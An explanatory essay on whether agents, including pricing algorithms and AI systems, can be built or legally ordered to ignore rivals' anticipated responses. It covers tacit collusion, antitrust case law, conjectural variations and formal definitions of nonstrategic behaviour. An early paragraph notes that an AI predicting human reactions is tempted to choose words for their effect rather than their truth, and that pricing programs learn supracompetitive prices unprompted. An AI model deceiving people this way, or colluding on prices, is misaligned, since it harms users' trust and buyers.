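# Can an AI agent be trained or constrained to ignore other agents' anticipated responses?

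## What does it mean to ignore how others will respond?

In economics and game theory, an agent is anyone or anything that chooses among actions, such as a shop owner, a company or a pricing program. An agent ignores other agents' responses when it chooses as if its action will not change what they do. Most capable agents take those responses into account. For example, a petrol station owner considering a price cut asks whether the station across the road will match it. The question for law and AI research is whether anyone can order, build or train an agent to leave that step out.

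Antitrust law provides one reason for wanting such an agent. Where there are only a few sellers, each may keep its price high because it expects the others to respond to a cut with cuts of their own. This is interdependent pricing, also called conscious parallelism or tacit collusion. It can leave buyers paying what a cartel would charge, yet *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) explains that American law permits it because the sellers never made an agreement. Software makes the problem more pressing. Fisher (2025) reports that two kinds of pricing program consistently learn to charge prices above the competitive level, without being instructed to or communicating with each other. One kind uses Q-learning, a trial-and-error method for finding which action earns the highest reward in each situation, and the other uses large language models. A program that ignored other sellers'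 responses would lack the usual reason for keeping its price high.

The other reason comes from AI safety. An AI system that predicts how a person will react to each thing it might write has an incentive to pick words that produce a useful reaction, whether or not they are true. Because deception is hard to define exactly, *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, an online proposal for a decision rule, suggests a broader restriction under which the agent chooses as if nothing it does can affect another agent's decision. Ward and colleagues address deception more directly by asking what an agent in any given game gains from causally influencing the others.

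### Best responses and two sellers

In game theory, a game is a situation in which each participant's result also depends on what the others do. A best response is an action that gives an agent the most it can get, given the others' behaviour. If every agent is playing a best response to the others, the result is a Nash equilibrium, and no agent can gain by changing its action alone. *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2020) represents a best response as an action aᵢ that maximises agent i's utility, uᵢ(aᵢ, s₋ᵢ), where s₋ᵢ stands for the behaviour of all the others. The formula holds s₋ᵢ fixed when aᵢ changes.

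In a simple example, two sellers have no costs, and each sells 12 − 2 × (own price) + (rival's price) units. A seller therefore loses customers when it raises its price and gains some when its rival does. Seller 1's profit is p₁(12 − 2p₁ + p₂). With p₂ fixed, profit peaks where 12 − 4p₁ + p₂ = 0, which gives the best response p₁ = (12 + p₂)/4. Seller 2 faces the same problem. Both conditions hold only when both prices are 4, and each seller then sells 8 units and earns 32. This Nash equilibrium is the competitive benchmark, and its price is well above the sellers' cost of zero.

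A single owner of both shops would earn more. With a common price p, each shop earns p(12 − p), which is greatest at a price of 6, with 6 units sold and a profit of 36. But if one seller takes the rival's price of 6 as fixed, the best response is to charge (12 + 6)/4 = 4.5. That seller then sells 9 units and earns 40.5, while the rival's profit drops to 27.

### Reacting, forecasting, anticipating and being predicted

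A seller *reacts* when it changes its price because of something a rival has already done. If the rival drops its price to 2, the seller's best response is 3.5, and it can choose that price without considering what happens next.

A seller *forecasts* when it predicts its rival's price and treats that price as fixed, as a farmer treats the weather. For example, a seller that expects its rival to charge 6 tomorrow, and therefore plans to charge 4.5, is forecasting.

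*Anticipating responses* means forecasting what others will do depending on one's own choice. For example, a seller might forecast what its rival will charge if the seller cuts its price to 4.5, and what the rival will charge if the seller stays at 6. The two forecasts may differ, and the seller chooses its price partly based on the response it expects.

An agent may also take account of *being predicted*, since others may have worked out its policy (the rule that determines what it does given what it sees). For example, if a shop is known for matching every discount within an hour, its rivals have a reason not to discount even before it changes any prices.

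The prohibition at issue applies to anticipating responses. An agent that obeys it can react as fast as it likes and forecast as well as it can. A good deal of the disagreement about whether the prohibition makes sense comes from people who have one of the other habits in mind. The Capitol Forum's *New Technologies, Old Assumptions*, for instance, restates the standard judicial objection as the point that judges cannot order firms not to react to competitors' prices. Such an order would indeed be absurd, since a seller could not even follow a falling market. It is also a much wider order than one against anticipating. (Whether a court could enforce the narrower one is a separate matter.)

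The terms "independent", "strategic" and "myopic" do not reliably identify agents that ignore others' responses. Sethi calls a firm's behaviour independent if the firm would have done the same no matter what its rivals did. A seller at the competitive benchmark does not meet this definition, because it charges 4 when its rival charges 4 but would charge 3.5 if its rival charged 2. Sethi then contrasts collusion with holding rivals' strategies constant, which is a weaker requirement and much closer to ignoring responses. Wright and Leyton-Brown note that most authors use "strategic" for agents who act on beliefs about other agents, and some use it for agents who pay any attention to the effects of their own actions. A seller who forecasts the rival's price and works out how its own price will affect its sales is strategic in both senses, but may still ignore responses completely. "Myopic"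 can mean not planning ahead, but *Linearly Coupled Communication Games* (2009) applies it to players who form no beliefs about how their actions will change their competitors' behaviour.

Two Amazon programs show why the distinctions matter. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition agency, sued the company in 2023. According to its complaint, as Sethi relates, a program named Project Nessie predicted how likely the cheapest rival store was to follow an Amazon price increase, raised the price when that was likely, and reversed the increase if the rival did not follow. Nessie therefore based its prices on an anticipated response. The complaint also describes a price-matching program. Publishers Weekly's *Taking a Closer Look at the FTC Lawsuit Against Amazon* (2023) summarises the alleged method, in which Amazon never changes a price first and matches rivals' increases and cuts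 to the penny, so that rivals gain no extra sales by discounting. Such a program need not forecast anything, because it works by rivals coming to predict what it will do. A ban on using anticipated responses that covered only the choice of each day's price would not cover the decision to install the program.

Amazon disputes this account. It told Fortune (2023) that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" Nessie. According to Courthouse News, Amazon said the tool was meant to stop price matching from driving prices unsustainably low, ran for a few years on a subset of products, and did not work as intended. No trial has tested either version. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether to keep a start date in late March 2027.

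Pricing programs can push prices up by reacting to each other, even if neither anticipates the other's response. In *Anticompetitive Interdependence in "Gullible" Pricing Algorithms*, Schwartz (2026) calls programs "gullible" if they copy a competitor's price and consider nothing else. In 2011, two Amazon booksellers each used one to price the same book. Bordeebook charged about 1.2706 times Profnath's price, and Profnath charged 0.9983 times Bordeebook's, so each round multiplied both prices by roughly 1.27. By mid-April the book cost millions of dollars.

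*Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) separates these habits more cleanly, in experiments where people played against three kinds of machine, with 20 people for each. Each person used a mouse or touchscreen to try to keep an on-screen bar as short as possible. The bar's height also depended on the machine's hidden action, and the machine had its own cost function to reduce.

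The first machine only reacted, shifting its action in whatever direction lowered its cost at that moment. When it adjusted slowly, play settled near the Nash equilibrium. When it adjusted fast, play moved to a point that was better for the person, who in effect led while the machine followed. The second machine anticipated responses by estimating from pairs of trials how the person responded to it, then optimising against that estimate. This didn't help the machine. The outcome moved further in the person's favour, although the change in actions was not statistically significant. The third machine tried slightly different slopes for its policy and moved towards whichever gave it a lower cost. It reached its own optimum at the person's expense, even though people were still responding optimally to the policy they faced.

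That last machine had no model of the person. It compared its own results under two policies, and those results already reflected the person's adaptation. A rule that prohibited only explicit predictions of the other party's response would have allowed this.

### Why the high price can last

In a single round, two sellers charging 6 each have a reason to cut their price. But real sellers compete repeatedly. Suppose one cuts its price to 4.5 and earns 40.5 until the rival reacts by charging 4 for good, a policy game theorists call a grim trigger. From then on, the first seller can do no better than charge 4 as well and earn 32 a period.

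Whether the cut pays depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of one unit of profit that arrives a period later. Staying at 6 is worth 36/(1 − δ). Cutting is worth 40.5 + 32δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ), staying is at least as good when

36 ≥ 40.5(1 − δ) + 32δ,

which means δ ≥ 4.5/8.5, or about 0.53.

This condition is easy to meet. A period here is the time the rival takes to react. At an annual interest rate of 10 per cent, δ is about 0.91 if the rival takes a year to react and 0.9997 if it takes a day. In a market like this one, impatience will rarely bring the price down. The price stays high because each seller expects its rival to respond, and Kaplow (2011), in *Direct versus Communications-Based Prohibitions on Price Fixing*, stresses that the calculation is the same whether that expectation comes from a secret meeting or from each seller's own understanding of the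 situation.

A seller that ignores responses skips the calculation, compares 40.5 with 36, and cuts its price. If both sellers choose this way and take turns, the successive prices are 4.5, 4.125 and 4.03, approaching 4.

Farrell (2023), in *The Oligopoly Problem, Trigger Strategies, and "Coordinated Effects"*, points out that the standard theory of repeated games covers only one sort of response. The permanent drop to 4, for example, punishes a price that is no longer in force when the punishment starts. More ordinarily, a rival responds to a price that is still in force, trimming its own price to win back some of the customers it is losing. This makes sense for the rival whatever anyone expected, whereas a punishment deters only a seller who foresees it or learns to expect it. So if sellers ignored responses, punishments would no longer deter them, but ordinary competitive responses would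 continue as before.

The antitrust scholar Donald Turner argued in 1962 that the number of sellers matters a great deal, and Farrell works through his example. A firm cuts its price by enough to win 990 sales from its competitors if none of them respond. Each competitor then cuts its own price by enough to win back all the sales it lost if no other competitor responded, drawing them evenly from all the other firms. The first firm still gains 980 sales if there are 100 equal firms, but only 495 if there are three. When there are many sellers, a firm that ignores responses therefore behaves almost exactly like one that anticipates them, so prohibiting firms from anticipating responses would change very little.

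### The conjectured response

Economists often summarize how a seller expects a rival to respond with one number, the conjectured response r. It is the amount by which the seller expects the rival's price to change when it raises its own price by one unit. RBB Economics' *Conjectural Variations and Competition Policy* (2011), a report for Britain's Office of Fair Trading, explains that a seller who expects rivals to follow a price increase expects to lose fewer customers by it, and so charges more.

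In the two-seller example, seller 1 still maximises p₁(12 − 2p₁ + p₂), but now believes that p₂ rises by r for each unit of p₁. The condition for a maximum gains a term:

12 − 4p₁ + p₂ + rp₁ = 0.

If both sellers hold the same belief and charge the same price p, this becomes 12 − 3p + rp = 0, so

p = 12/(3 − r).

| Conjectured response r | Price | Units sold by each | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
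| −1 (rival moves the opposite way) | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 0 (responses ignored) | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| 0.5 (rival follows halfway) | 4.8 | 7.2 | 34.56 |
| 1 (rival matches fully) | 6 | 6 | 36 |

Ignoring responses means r = 0. The agent may know how rivals will respond but leave this out when it chooses its price. In this market, a rival that plays its best response raises its price by a quarter of a unit for every unit the agent raises its own, so an agent that expected rivals to keep their prices fixed would be wrong.

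A correct belief about such replies also doesn't raise the price very much. *Learning in Conjectural Stackelberg Games* (2025) treats a conjecture as a function from a player's own action to another player's action, and r is the slope of that function. Conjectures are consistent when they match how the other player behaves. A seller with conjecture r changes its price by 1/(4 − r) for each one-unit change in its rival's price, so consistency requires r = 1/(4 − r). This gives r = 2 − √3, about 0.27, and a price of 4.39. For the price to reach 6, sellers must expect their rivals to match price changes fully or to punish undercutting.

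Suppose the rival matches any lasting price change exactly, but one period late. A seller who gives the first period a weight of 1 − δ and all later periods a combined weight of δ has no reason to move from a common price of 12/(3 − δ), which is the earlier result with δ in place of r. Fast matching is therefore nearly as good for the sellers as instant matching.

The conjecture r is attractive because it summarizes a complicated process over time in one number. RBB Economics acknowledges that it fits awkwardly into a one-shot game, where nobody can respond to anything, and that attempts to derive it from dynamic models have produced zero, negative and positive values depending on the model. An estimate of r from market data is also little help in working out how the prices came about. A value of 0.5 would mean prices above the competitive benchmark, but the sellers might be anticipating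 one another's responses or running programs that only copy.

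## Why have courts refused to order firms to ignore their rivals' reactions?

American judges who permit interdependent pricing rarely defend it. They permit it because the law against cartels applies only when firms have made an agreement, and because they doubt that any court could write a workable order against it. The second reason is more relevant here because it amounts to a claim that nobody can make a firm ignore its rivals' responses.

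### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels since 1890, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade, all of which require at least two parties. Competitors who agree to raise prices break the law even if they can point to some benefit. The penalties include up to ten years in prison and damages of three times what buyers overpaid (Leslie 2025, *Antitrust's Interdependence Paradox*). But a seller that reaches the same high price just by watching its rivals commits no offence.

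The line between lawful parallel pricing and an agreement can be thin. Kaplow (2015), in *Competition Agencies and Price Fixing*, describes two petrol stations on opposite corners that use their price signs to raise prices together and keep them there. Virtually everyone thinks this is legal. If the two owners met in a bar and told each other exactly what the signs convey, everyone would call it an agreement.

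Conspirators usually hide their meetings, so most plaintiffs have to rely on circumstantial evidence. They show that prices moved together and then add "plus factors", facts that make a secret agreement more likely, such as direct contact between rivals. The US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Overview of the Application of the US Antitrust Laws to Oligopoly Behavior* (1999) sorts the cases into five kinds. In one of them, firms coordinate "simply by observing and anticipating the conduct of their rivals", and the agencies thought the law probably could not reach it. They can still block a merger that would make such pricing easier. But Section 1 of the Sherman Act does little to stop it in a market that already has only a few sellers, if those sellers never talk to each other.

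### Turner's argument and Breyer's question

Courts took much of their reasoning from a 1962 article by Donald Turner. Lopatka (1996), in *Solving the Oligopoly Problem*, counted 65 judicial opinions citing it. Turner started from the premise that a rational seller with few competitors considers how they will react to any price change. He concluded that the law should not treat sellers as conspirators merely because they "take into account the probable reactions of competitors" (quoted in Davis and Reddy, 2020, *AI and Interdependent Pricing*).

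According to Panner (2018), in *Sorting the Collusive Goats from the Consciously Parallel Sheep*, Turner accepted that Section 1 might be broad enough to cover interdependent pricing but objected that no remedy was possible. The usual remedy would be an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. Suppose a court orders one of the two sellers in the running example to ignore responses while both are charging 6. The seller should then cut its price to 4.5. Its manager knows that the rival will probably follow, but the order requires the manager to choose as if it would not. If the manager stays at 6 and explains that demand looks strong this month, the court has little evidence beyond the manager's word.

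The alternative is to order a particular price, which makes the court a price regulator. Drawing on this reasoning, the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission wrote that a prohibition would force competitors to act irrationally, and that the only possible remedies were regulating prices or breaking up large firms. Breakups would sacrifice economies of scale and discourage successful companies from growing.

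The agencies also equated ignoring interdependence with pricing as if the market were perfectly competitive, which overstates what an order would require. Price falls to cost in a perfectly competitive market, but sellers that ignore each other's responses would price that low only if their products were identical. Many sellers would therefore still earn a healthy profit under an order to ignore responses.

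The best-known version of Turner's objection comes from Stephen Breyer, who later joined the Supreme Court. In *Clamp-all Corporation v. Cast Iron Soil Pipe Institute*, Breyer (1988) rejected a claim by a maker of pipe couplings against a trade association and several of its members, who had published identical price lists. Breyer thought the lists showed only that each member had copied the industry leader, since a higher price would lose customers and a lower one would likely provoke matching cuts. He said that courts leave such pricing alone, even though it is undesirable, because a remedy is "close to impossible" to devise. He asked how one orders a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors".

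Breyer did not try to draft such an order, and he had no reason to in this case, because Clamp-All competed with the firms it was suing and would have benefited from high prices for their couplings. His question settled little, but later writers have kept repeating it and have sometimes overstated it. Leslie, who accepts Breyer's point, describes the impractical remedy as one that forbids firms from considering their rivals' prices, which is the same overstatement as in The Capitol Forum's version.

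The same opinion describes a practice that regulators did ban without proof of an agreement. Under basing-point pricing, every firm in an industry charges for freight as if all its goods came from one place, say Chicago, wherever its factories are. A firm can then easily tell when a competitor is quietly undercutting it by absorbing some of the freight cost. The Federal Trade Commission prohibited this, and an appeals court upheld the ban in 1948. Breyer attributes the different treatment to the agencies' belief that they could devise a suitable remedy. A firm can stop quoting freight from Chicago without changing how it thinks about its rivals, and an inspector can check its invoices.

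### Posner's two positions

Richard Posner, a law professor who later became a federal appeals judge, attacked Turner's argument in 1969. By Lopatka's account, Posner held that prices above the competitive level are never inevitable, however few sellers there are. He drew on the economist George Stigler, who had shown in 1964 that colluding firms have to settle on a price, detect undercutting, and punish it. A seller that could gain by undercutting but holds back is making a choice, which the law can penalise. Posner proposed using economic evidence to find tacit collusion and applying the ordinary Section 1 penalties to it.

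Posner held this view for more than forty years. In 2001, in a passage Kaplow quotes, he still called it "a detail" whether colluding sellers had organised themselves in a way that left evidence of communication. In 2013 Kaplow published a book that made a much longer case for the same general approach. Harvard Law School's *Fixing Price Fixing* reports that Posner predicted people would come to see it as "the definitive work on price fixing". But Panner says Posner promptly changed his mind and decided that Turner had been right, because tacit collusion "defies effective remediation".

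Posner (2015) ruled for the four big American wireless carriers in *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation*. Between 2005 and 2008, the carriers had made ten price increases in total, each raising its price for a single text message to 20 cents while costs were falling. A T-Mobile executive called the company's latest increase "colusive [sic] and opportunistic" in an email. Posner reasoned that the email did not suggest an explicit agreement, and that tacit collusion is legal.

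He then considered what would follow if tacit collusion were illegal. If market conditions led all sellers to the price that maximises their joint profit, without any agreement, each would need some other way to find a lawful price. A seller might have to charge its costs plus a reasonable return and be ready to prove it, much as a regulated electricity company does. A newcomer that charged the going price would be colluding as soon as it entered, so the law might discourage entry that could bring prices down.

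Posner also worried about "sleepers", customers who stay with their usual seller and never shop around. A firm may decide not to offer discounts to a rival's sleepers because the rival would retaliate. A court that ordered the firm to ignore that reaction would have to decide whether the firm must pursue those customers, and how hard it must try. Firms that follow a price leader may do so because they think the leader understands demand better than they do.

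These are mostly objections to the remedy that Posner himself once favoured. They concern how honest sellers would act if they feared a penalty, and a better-worded injunction would not resolve them.

### Penalising the price increase

Kaplow proposes a "direct approach" in which sellers would be liable if there were strong enough evidence that they had coordinated to raise prices, however they did it. The law would use fines, and perhaps prison for individuals, to make coordination unprofitable, so no court would have to tell a firm how to think. Kaplow therefore rejects the complaint that a prohibition asks firms to be irrational. Fraud and pollution can also be profitable until the law penalises them, and nobody concludes that the law should allow them.

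In the two-seller example, moving from a common price of 4 to one of 6 gains each seller 4 per period, and no other common price gains more. An expected penalty above 4 per period would therefore remove the motive to coordinate on any common price. The sellers could still anticipate each other's responses in as much detail as they like, because coordinating would leave them worse off.

A smaller penalty would also make the high price somewhat harder to sustain. If the expected penalty is 2, staying at 6 is worth 34 per period. Assuming a seller who undercuts escapes the penalty, the discount factor needed to sustain the high price rises from about 0.53 to 0.76. Rivals who can react within a day would still have a discount factor well above that.

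The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Leslie cites estimates that authorities investigate or prosecute only about a tenth of price-fixing conspiracies. A seller in the example gains 4 from each period of high prices, so at that rate the penalty would have to exceed 40 per period, which is more than the seller's entire profit. Triple damages would fall slightly short. Buyers overpay each seller by 2 on each of 6 units, or 12 in total, so triple damages would be 36, and a one-in-ten chance of paying that amounts to an expected penalty of 3.6. Sellers who never talk might be harder to catch than conspirators, so the penalties might have to be higher still. Higher penalties would make it more important not to penalise the wrong firms.

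### Which price is lawful?

Besides Posner's cost-plus price, a seller could defend charging whatever is best for it given its rivals' current prices. Suppose a new owner takes over one of the two shops while the other is charging 6. The new owner could charge 4.5 and justify that price without any expectation about how the rival will respond. This answers part of Posner's worry about newcomers, since 4.5 is above the competitive benchmark of 4 but involves no collusion.

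A court would have a harder time than the seller, because it would have to reconstruct costs and demand from records. A mistake could make competitive behaviour look like collusion. Suppose demand grows, and each seller now sells 15 − 2 × (own price) + (rival's price) units. Two sellers that ignore each other's responses will both raise their prices from 4 to 5. A court that missed the change in demand would see two firms raise their prices by 25 per cent at the same time, with no increase in costs.

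Panner, who represented Verizon in the text-messaging case, argues that the carriers' price increases were similarly innocent. Charging more for single messages raised revenue from a small group of customers and encouraged others to buy monthly bundles. The first carrier to raise its price would have been no worse off if nobody had followed. Panner compares the increase to an airline introducing a fee for checked bags and using the money to lower its fares. Other airlines may copy the fee because it works, but the first airline does not need them to.

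This suggests testing whether a price increase would have been profitable if no rival had followed it. In the original example, a seller that alone raises its price from 4 to 6 sells only 4 units, and its profit falls from 32 to 24. Such an increase makes sense only if the seller expects rivals to follow. After the growth in demand, a seller that alone raises its price from 4 to 5 earns 45 instead of 44. The test gets both cases right, but it still requires an estimate of demand.

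Kaplow argues that his approach would not turn courts into price regulators, because they would penalise past coordination rather than set future prices. He concedes in his 2011 article that measuring how far sellers raised the price is a major challenge in setting fines, but points out that the problem is in principle the same for a cartel that met in secret. This is a better answer about what courts can calculate than about what sellers can know in advance. A firm can stay clear of cartel law by never discussing prices with its competitors, however a court later judges its prices, but under the direct approach it would have no equally simple way to be safe.

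### Kaplow's answer on error costs

Kaplow agrees that mistakes are the central problem. If courts sometimes punish innocent firms, other firms may avoid good business decisions for fear of the same treatment, an effect lawyers call chilling. But he argues that the present rule leads courts to make the wrong mistakes.

Three markets could have equally suspicious price records. The first has twenty sellers of made-to-order goods, the second has six sellers of similar goods, and the third has two sellers of identical goods who can always see each other's prices. In the first market, coordination would be so difficult that the record probably has some other explanation, and a sensible court would let those sellers go under either approach. In the second, coordination is possible but the sellers would probably have needed to talk, so a court looking for a secret agreement may infer one. In the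 third, coordination is easiest, but that court may well acquit the sellers because they can argue that they had no need to talk.

The easier it is for firms to coordinate, the more likely it is that coordination caused the high prices, the more harm it probably did, and the lower the risk of punishing an innocent firm. Yet beyond a certain point, the present rule treats the ease of coordination as a defence. Kaplow calls this the paradox of proof. The direct approach would set a threshold for ease of coordination and hold sellers liable in every market above it. Kaplow argues that for the same number of penalties, this would deter more harm and discourage honest conduct less.

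The argument compares two rules that punish equally often, so it does not show how often courts should punish. If the risk of false convictions is high and little coordination would escape punishment, Kaplow sees some merit in a third rule, under which circumstantial evidence would never be enough to convict. He also admits there is little evidence on how much coordination each rule would prevent or how many mistakes it would cause. Davis and Reddy note that he calls his policy conclusion "quite tentative".

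### Do firms coordinate as easily as courts assume?

Turner and Kaplow disagree about the remedy, but both treat coordination without conspiracy as a serious possibility in markets with few sellers. Leslie thinks courts now accept that possibility far too readily. They discount evidence of conspiracy because the sellers might have coordinated without conspiring. In a case about guitars and amplifiers, for instance, a federal appeals court said that alleging a shared motive to conspire merely restates that firms in the market are interdependent. Leslie finds that courts have used this reasoning to dismiss more than a dozen kinds of plus factor.

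Leslie objects that talking helps even when there are only a few firms. Conspirators can negotiate a price, renegotiate it when costs change, and clear up misunderstandings before they turn into price wars. They can also enforce the deal. In some cartels, a firm that sells more than its share has to buy goods from members that sold less. Sellers who only watch one another have none of these tools. Leslie adds that firms in concentrated markets are known to form cartels, and that they would have little reason to take that risk if they could get the same result legally.

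The cartels show that talking is often worth the risk, but not how high prices would have gone without it. Markets where silent coordination worked well would produce no cartel to discover. Still, Leslie's argument weakens Turner's belief that high prices are sometimes inevitable. It also challenges Kaplow's example of the third market, because a court that accepted it would be more willing to infer a secret agreement there. Leslie would keep the agreement requirement and have judges learn more about how cartels work. Davis and Reddy complicate all of these positions by suggesting that pricing software may be able to coordinate among many more sellers than people can.

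### Ordering a method or penalising a result

Breyer and Kaplow discuss different remedies. An order to ignore rivals' responses would control how a firm chooses its price but allow any price that resulted, so nobody would have to announce a lawful price. The seller who charges 4.5 against a rival's 6 would comply, and so would the two sellers who move to 5 when demand grows. But the court would have to know why a manager chose 6, and a manager who did anticipate the rival's response can give the same explanation as one who misjudged demand.

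A penalty that is large enough and likely enough works even if nobody can observe the manager's reasoning. However, someone has to estimate what the price would have been without coordination, and innocent firms pay penalties when that estimate is wrong.

Kaplow's version would still require courts to examine some of the firms' reasoning. He would penalise coordinated price increases, including cases where firms avoid cutting prices because they expect retaliation, so a court would have to establish that this had happened. It could look at price wars, market conditions and internal documents. A memo saying that the company "knows" its rivals will match an increase would be powerful evidence under the direct approach, but it is not enough today because it does not show how the firms reached their understanding. The two Amazon booksellers with copying programs might escape both remedies, since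 the programs did not anticipate anything and it is doubtful that they coordinated in Kaplow's sense.

Under Kaplow's scheme, a court does this work once, after the fact, but a court enforcing an injunction would have to keep doing it for as long as the order lasted. Breyer had good reason to think that would be hopeless for a firm run by people, because a judge can't inspect or rewrite people's reasoning, though a judge may be able to do both with a pricing program.

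## Can nonstrategic behaviour be defined exactly?

A court may not be able to tell whether a pricing program is nonstrategic by checking its code for predictions of what a rival will do, because a rule that never mentions other agents can be equivalent to one that models them. Wright and Leyton-Brown give the example of the maxmax rule, under which an agent picks the action with the highest possible payoff.

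Suppose the two sellers in the running example can charge anything up to 6. At any price a seller picks, its best case is that the rival charges 6, so the maxmax rule selects 4.5. One programmer could write this rule as "find the highest profit in my own profit table and charge the corresponding price". Another could write "expect the rival to do whatever makes my highest profit possible, then play the best response". Only the second program includes a belief about the rival, yet both always charge the same price. It would make little sense to ban one and allow the other, so a useful definition has to classify rules by what they do, regardless of how they are written.

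### Levels of reasoning

The problem comes from behavioural game theory, where researchers try to predict how people actually play games. Level-k models sort players by how many steps of reasoning they take. A level-0 player does not reason about other players. A level-1 player best responds to level-0 players, a level-2 player best responds to level-1 players, and so on. Every higher level therefore depends on what the modeller assumes about level 0.

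Most modellers had level-0 players choose at random, which is plainly nonstrategic. But *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016) found that predictions improved greatly with a richer level-0 rule that gave weight to maxmax, the best worst case, fairness and symmetry. Others went further and had a neural network learn the level-0 rule from data. It then became hard to be sure that the "nonstrategic" part of the model involved no strategic reasoning.

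### The definitions

Wright and Leyton-Brown define a behavioural model as a function fᵢ that takes a whole game G and returns a probability for each of agent i's actions. The game consists of the agents, their possible actions, and the payoff each agent gets from every combination of actions. The number of actions must be finite, so the sellers' prices would have to be, for example, in whole cents.

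Wright and Leyton-Brown call a behavioural model strategic if it meets two conditions. They made both conditions very weak, so a model that fails either one is clearly nonstrategic.

An agent meets the first condition, *other responsiveness*, if changing only other agents' payoffs can change what it does. Formally, there are two games G and G′ in which uᵢ(a) = u′ᵢ(a) for every combination of actions a, but fᵢ(G) ≠ fᵢ(G′).

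The second, *dominance responsiveness*, requires a minimum of self-interest. An action strictly dominates another if it gives the agent a higher payoff whatever the other agents do, and it is strictly dominant if it strictly dominates all the agent's other actions. If an action is strictly dominant in G, and some other action strictly dominates it in G′, then the agent must behave differently in the two games, so fᵢ(G) ≠ fᵢ(G′). It need not play the dominant action in either game.

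To find rules that can never be strategic, Wright and Leyton-Brown limit the information a rule can use. An agent that reasons about a self-interested rival needs to know two things about each outcome: what it pays the rival, to predict the rival's choice, and what it pays the agent, to make its own. An *elementary* model gets only one number per outcome. It has the form

fᵢ(G) = h(Φ(G)),

where Φ(G) replaces the list of payoffs u(a) at each outcome with a single score φ(u(a)), and h can be any function that turns the resulting table of scores into behaviour.

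Maxmax scores each outcome by the agent's own payoff. A "fair" rule scores each outcome by the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs and prefers the smallest gap. The "max welfare" rule adds up everyone's payoffs and picks the agent's action in the outcome with the highest total. The last two rules use other agents' payoffs without predicting anyone's behaviour, so Wright and Leyton-Brown did not define nonstrategic agents as those that ignore other agents' payoffs.

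### Packing two numbers into one

Limiting a rule to one number per outcome has no effect if that number can encode both agents' payoffs. If all profits are whole numbers below 100, a program can record a profit of 32 for itself and 27 for its rival as 3227, then read both back. Longer strings of digits can do the same for any pair of numbers. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore require φ to satisfy a *no-smuggling* condition. Either one agent's payoff determines the score, or for every agent i there are two payoff lists x and x′ with xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ and φ(x) = φ(x′). A sum meets this condition, because a total of 59 could be 32 and 27 or 30 and 29.

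The 2020 version of the condition is too easy to satisfy. A program could round both profits to the nearest whole number before packing them together. Profits of 32.1 and 32.2 would then produce the same score, as the condition requires, but the score would still contain almost all the information about both sellers' payoffs. The program could use that information to work out the rival's best price and respond to it. The program would still count as nonstrategic, because it would miss an action that was better by only a cent and so fail dominance responsiveness.

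In a 2022 revision, Wright and Leyton-Brown tightened the definition by adding a condition called *non-encoding*. It requires that for every possible score and every distance b, there are two payoff lists with that score in which agent i's payoffs differ by more than b. A sum still meets this condition, since a total of 64 could come from 32 and 32 or from 1,032 and −968, but the packed and rounded profits do not. The revision also replaces dominance responsiveness with *domination aversion*, which requires an agent to almost never play an action that is worse than another by a large enough margin. The program that rounds its profits does this, so the revised definition correctly classifies it as strategic.

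### The theorem and its proof

The main theorem of the 2020 version is that a dominance-responsive model is strategic if and only if it is not elementary. Suppose some elementary rule were strategic. If its score depends only on the agent's own payoff, changing the other agents' payoffs leaves every score, and so the agent's behaviour, unchanged. The rule is therefore not other responsive, which contradicts the assumption that it is strategic.

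Otherwise, the no-smuggling condition guarantees that two payoff lists exist with the same score but different payoffs for the agent. If the score is the sum, (3, 1) and (1, 3) are such a pair. Wright and Leyton-Brown use such a pair to build two small games. In both games, each agent has two actions, but the other agent's choice doesn't affect anyone's payoff.

| Agent's action | Payoffs in the first game (agent, other) | Payoffs in the second game (agent, other) |
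|---|---|---|
| Up | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |
| Down | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

Up is strictly dominant in the first game, and Down strictly dominates it in the second. A dominance-responsive agent must therefore behave differently in the two games. But every outcome in both games scores 4, so an elementary rule must behave identically in them. This is again a contradiction, so no elementary rule is strategic.

The other direction starts with a dominance-responsive rule that is not strategic. Such a rule cannot be other-responsive, which means that other agents' payoffs never affect it. Scoring each outcome by the agent's own payoff therefore preserves all the information the rule uses, so the rule is elementary. The 2022 version proves the corresponding result for domination-averse rules, using games in which the gap between Up and Down is large.

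A certificate of this kind would be easier to produce than a proof that no strategic description of a rule exists, because the programmer only has to show the score and the function h. But a regulator could not approve a program just by approving each of its rules, because the combination may be strategic even if each rule is not. Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that choosing at random between elementary rules is nonstrategic, but using them in sequence may not be. Their example first rules out dominated actions and, if there are none, applies max welfare. Each step is elementary, but the combination is strategic, because the first step protects the agent's own payoff and the second makes the other agent's payoff matter. An agent that knows its own payoff and the total can find a single rival's payoff by subtraction. Such sequences still cannot reproduce Nash equilibrium or the higher levels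 of level-k reasoning.

### Neural networks on both sides of the line

The worry about learned rules was justified. *ElementaryNet* (d’Eon, Murad and colleagues, 2026) examines GameNet, a network that its designers had divided into a level-0 part and a part for strategic reasoning. The paper proves that the level-0 part can reason strategically by itself, and gives weights that make it do so. With those weights, the network finds the rival's maxmax action from the rival's payoffs, keeps only its own payoffs for the case where the rival takes that action, and chooses a slightly noisy best response. In the two-seller example, it would predict a price of 4.5 from the rival and favour a price close to 4.125.

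This does not prove that GameNet had learned to do this in training, but it helps explain the odd earlier finding that GameNet predicted people best when it treated them all as level-0 players. That part of the network could compute more than its designers' label suggested.

d'Eon and colleagues then built ElementaryNet, which first reduces the payoffs at each outcome to a weighted sum. A weighted sum always satisfies the non-encoding condition unless it depends on one payoff alone, which the definition also allows. The rest of the network can therefore be as complicated as its designers like, and no amount of training can make it strategic. The researchers tested it on 26,553 choices that people had made in 366 games. With a separate strategic component added, ElementaryNet predicted people about as well as GameNet did. Without one, it did worse than a simple model that combined strategic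 reasoning with random level-0 play.

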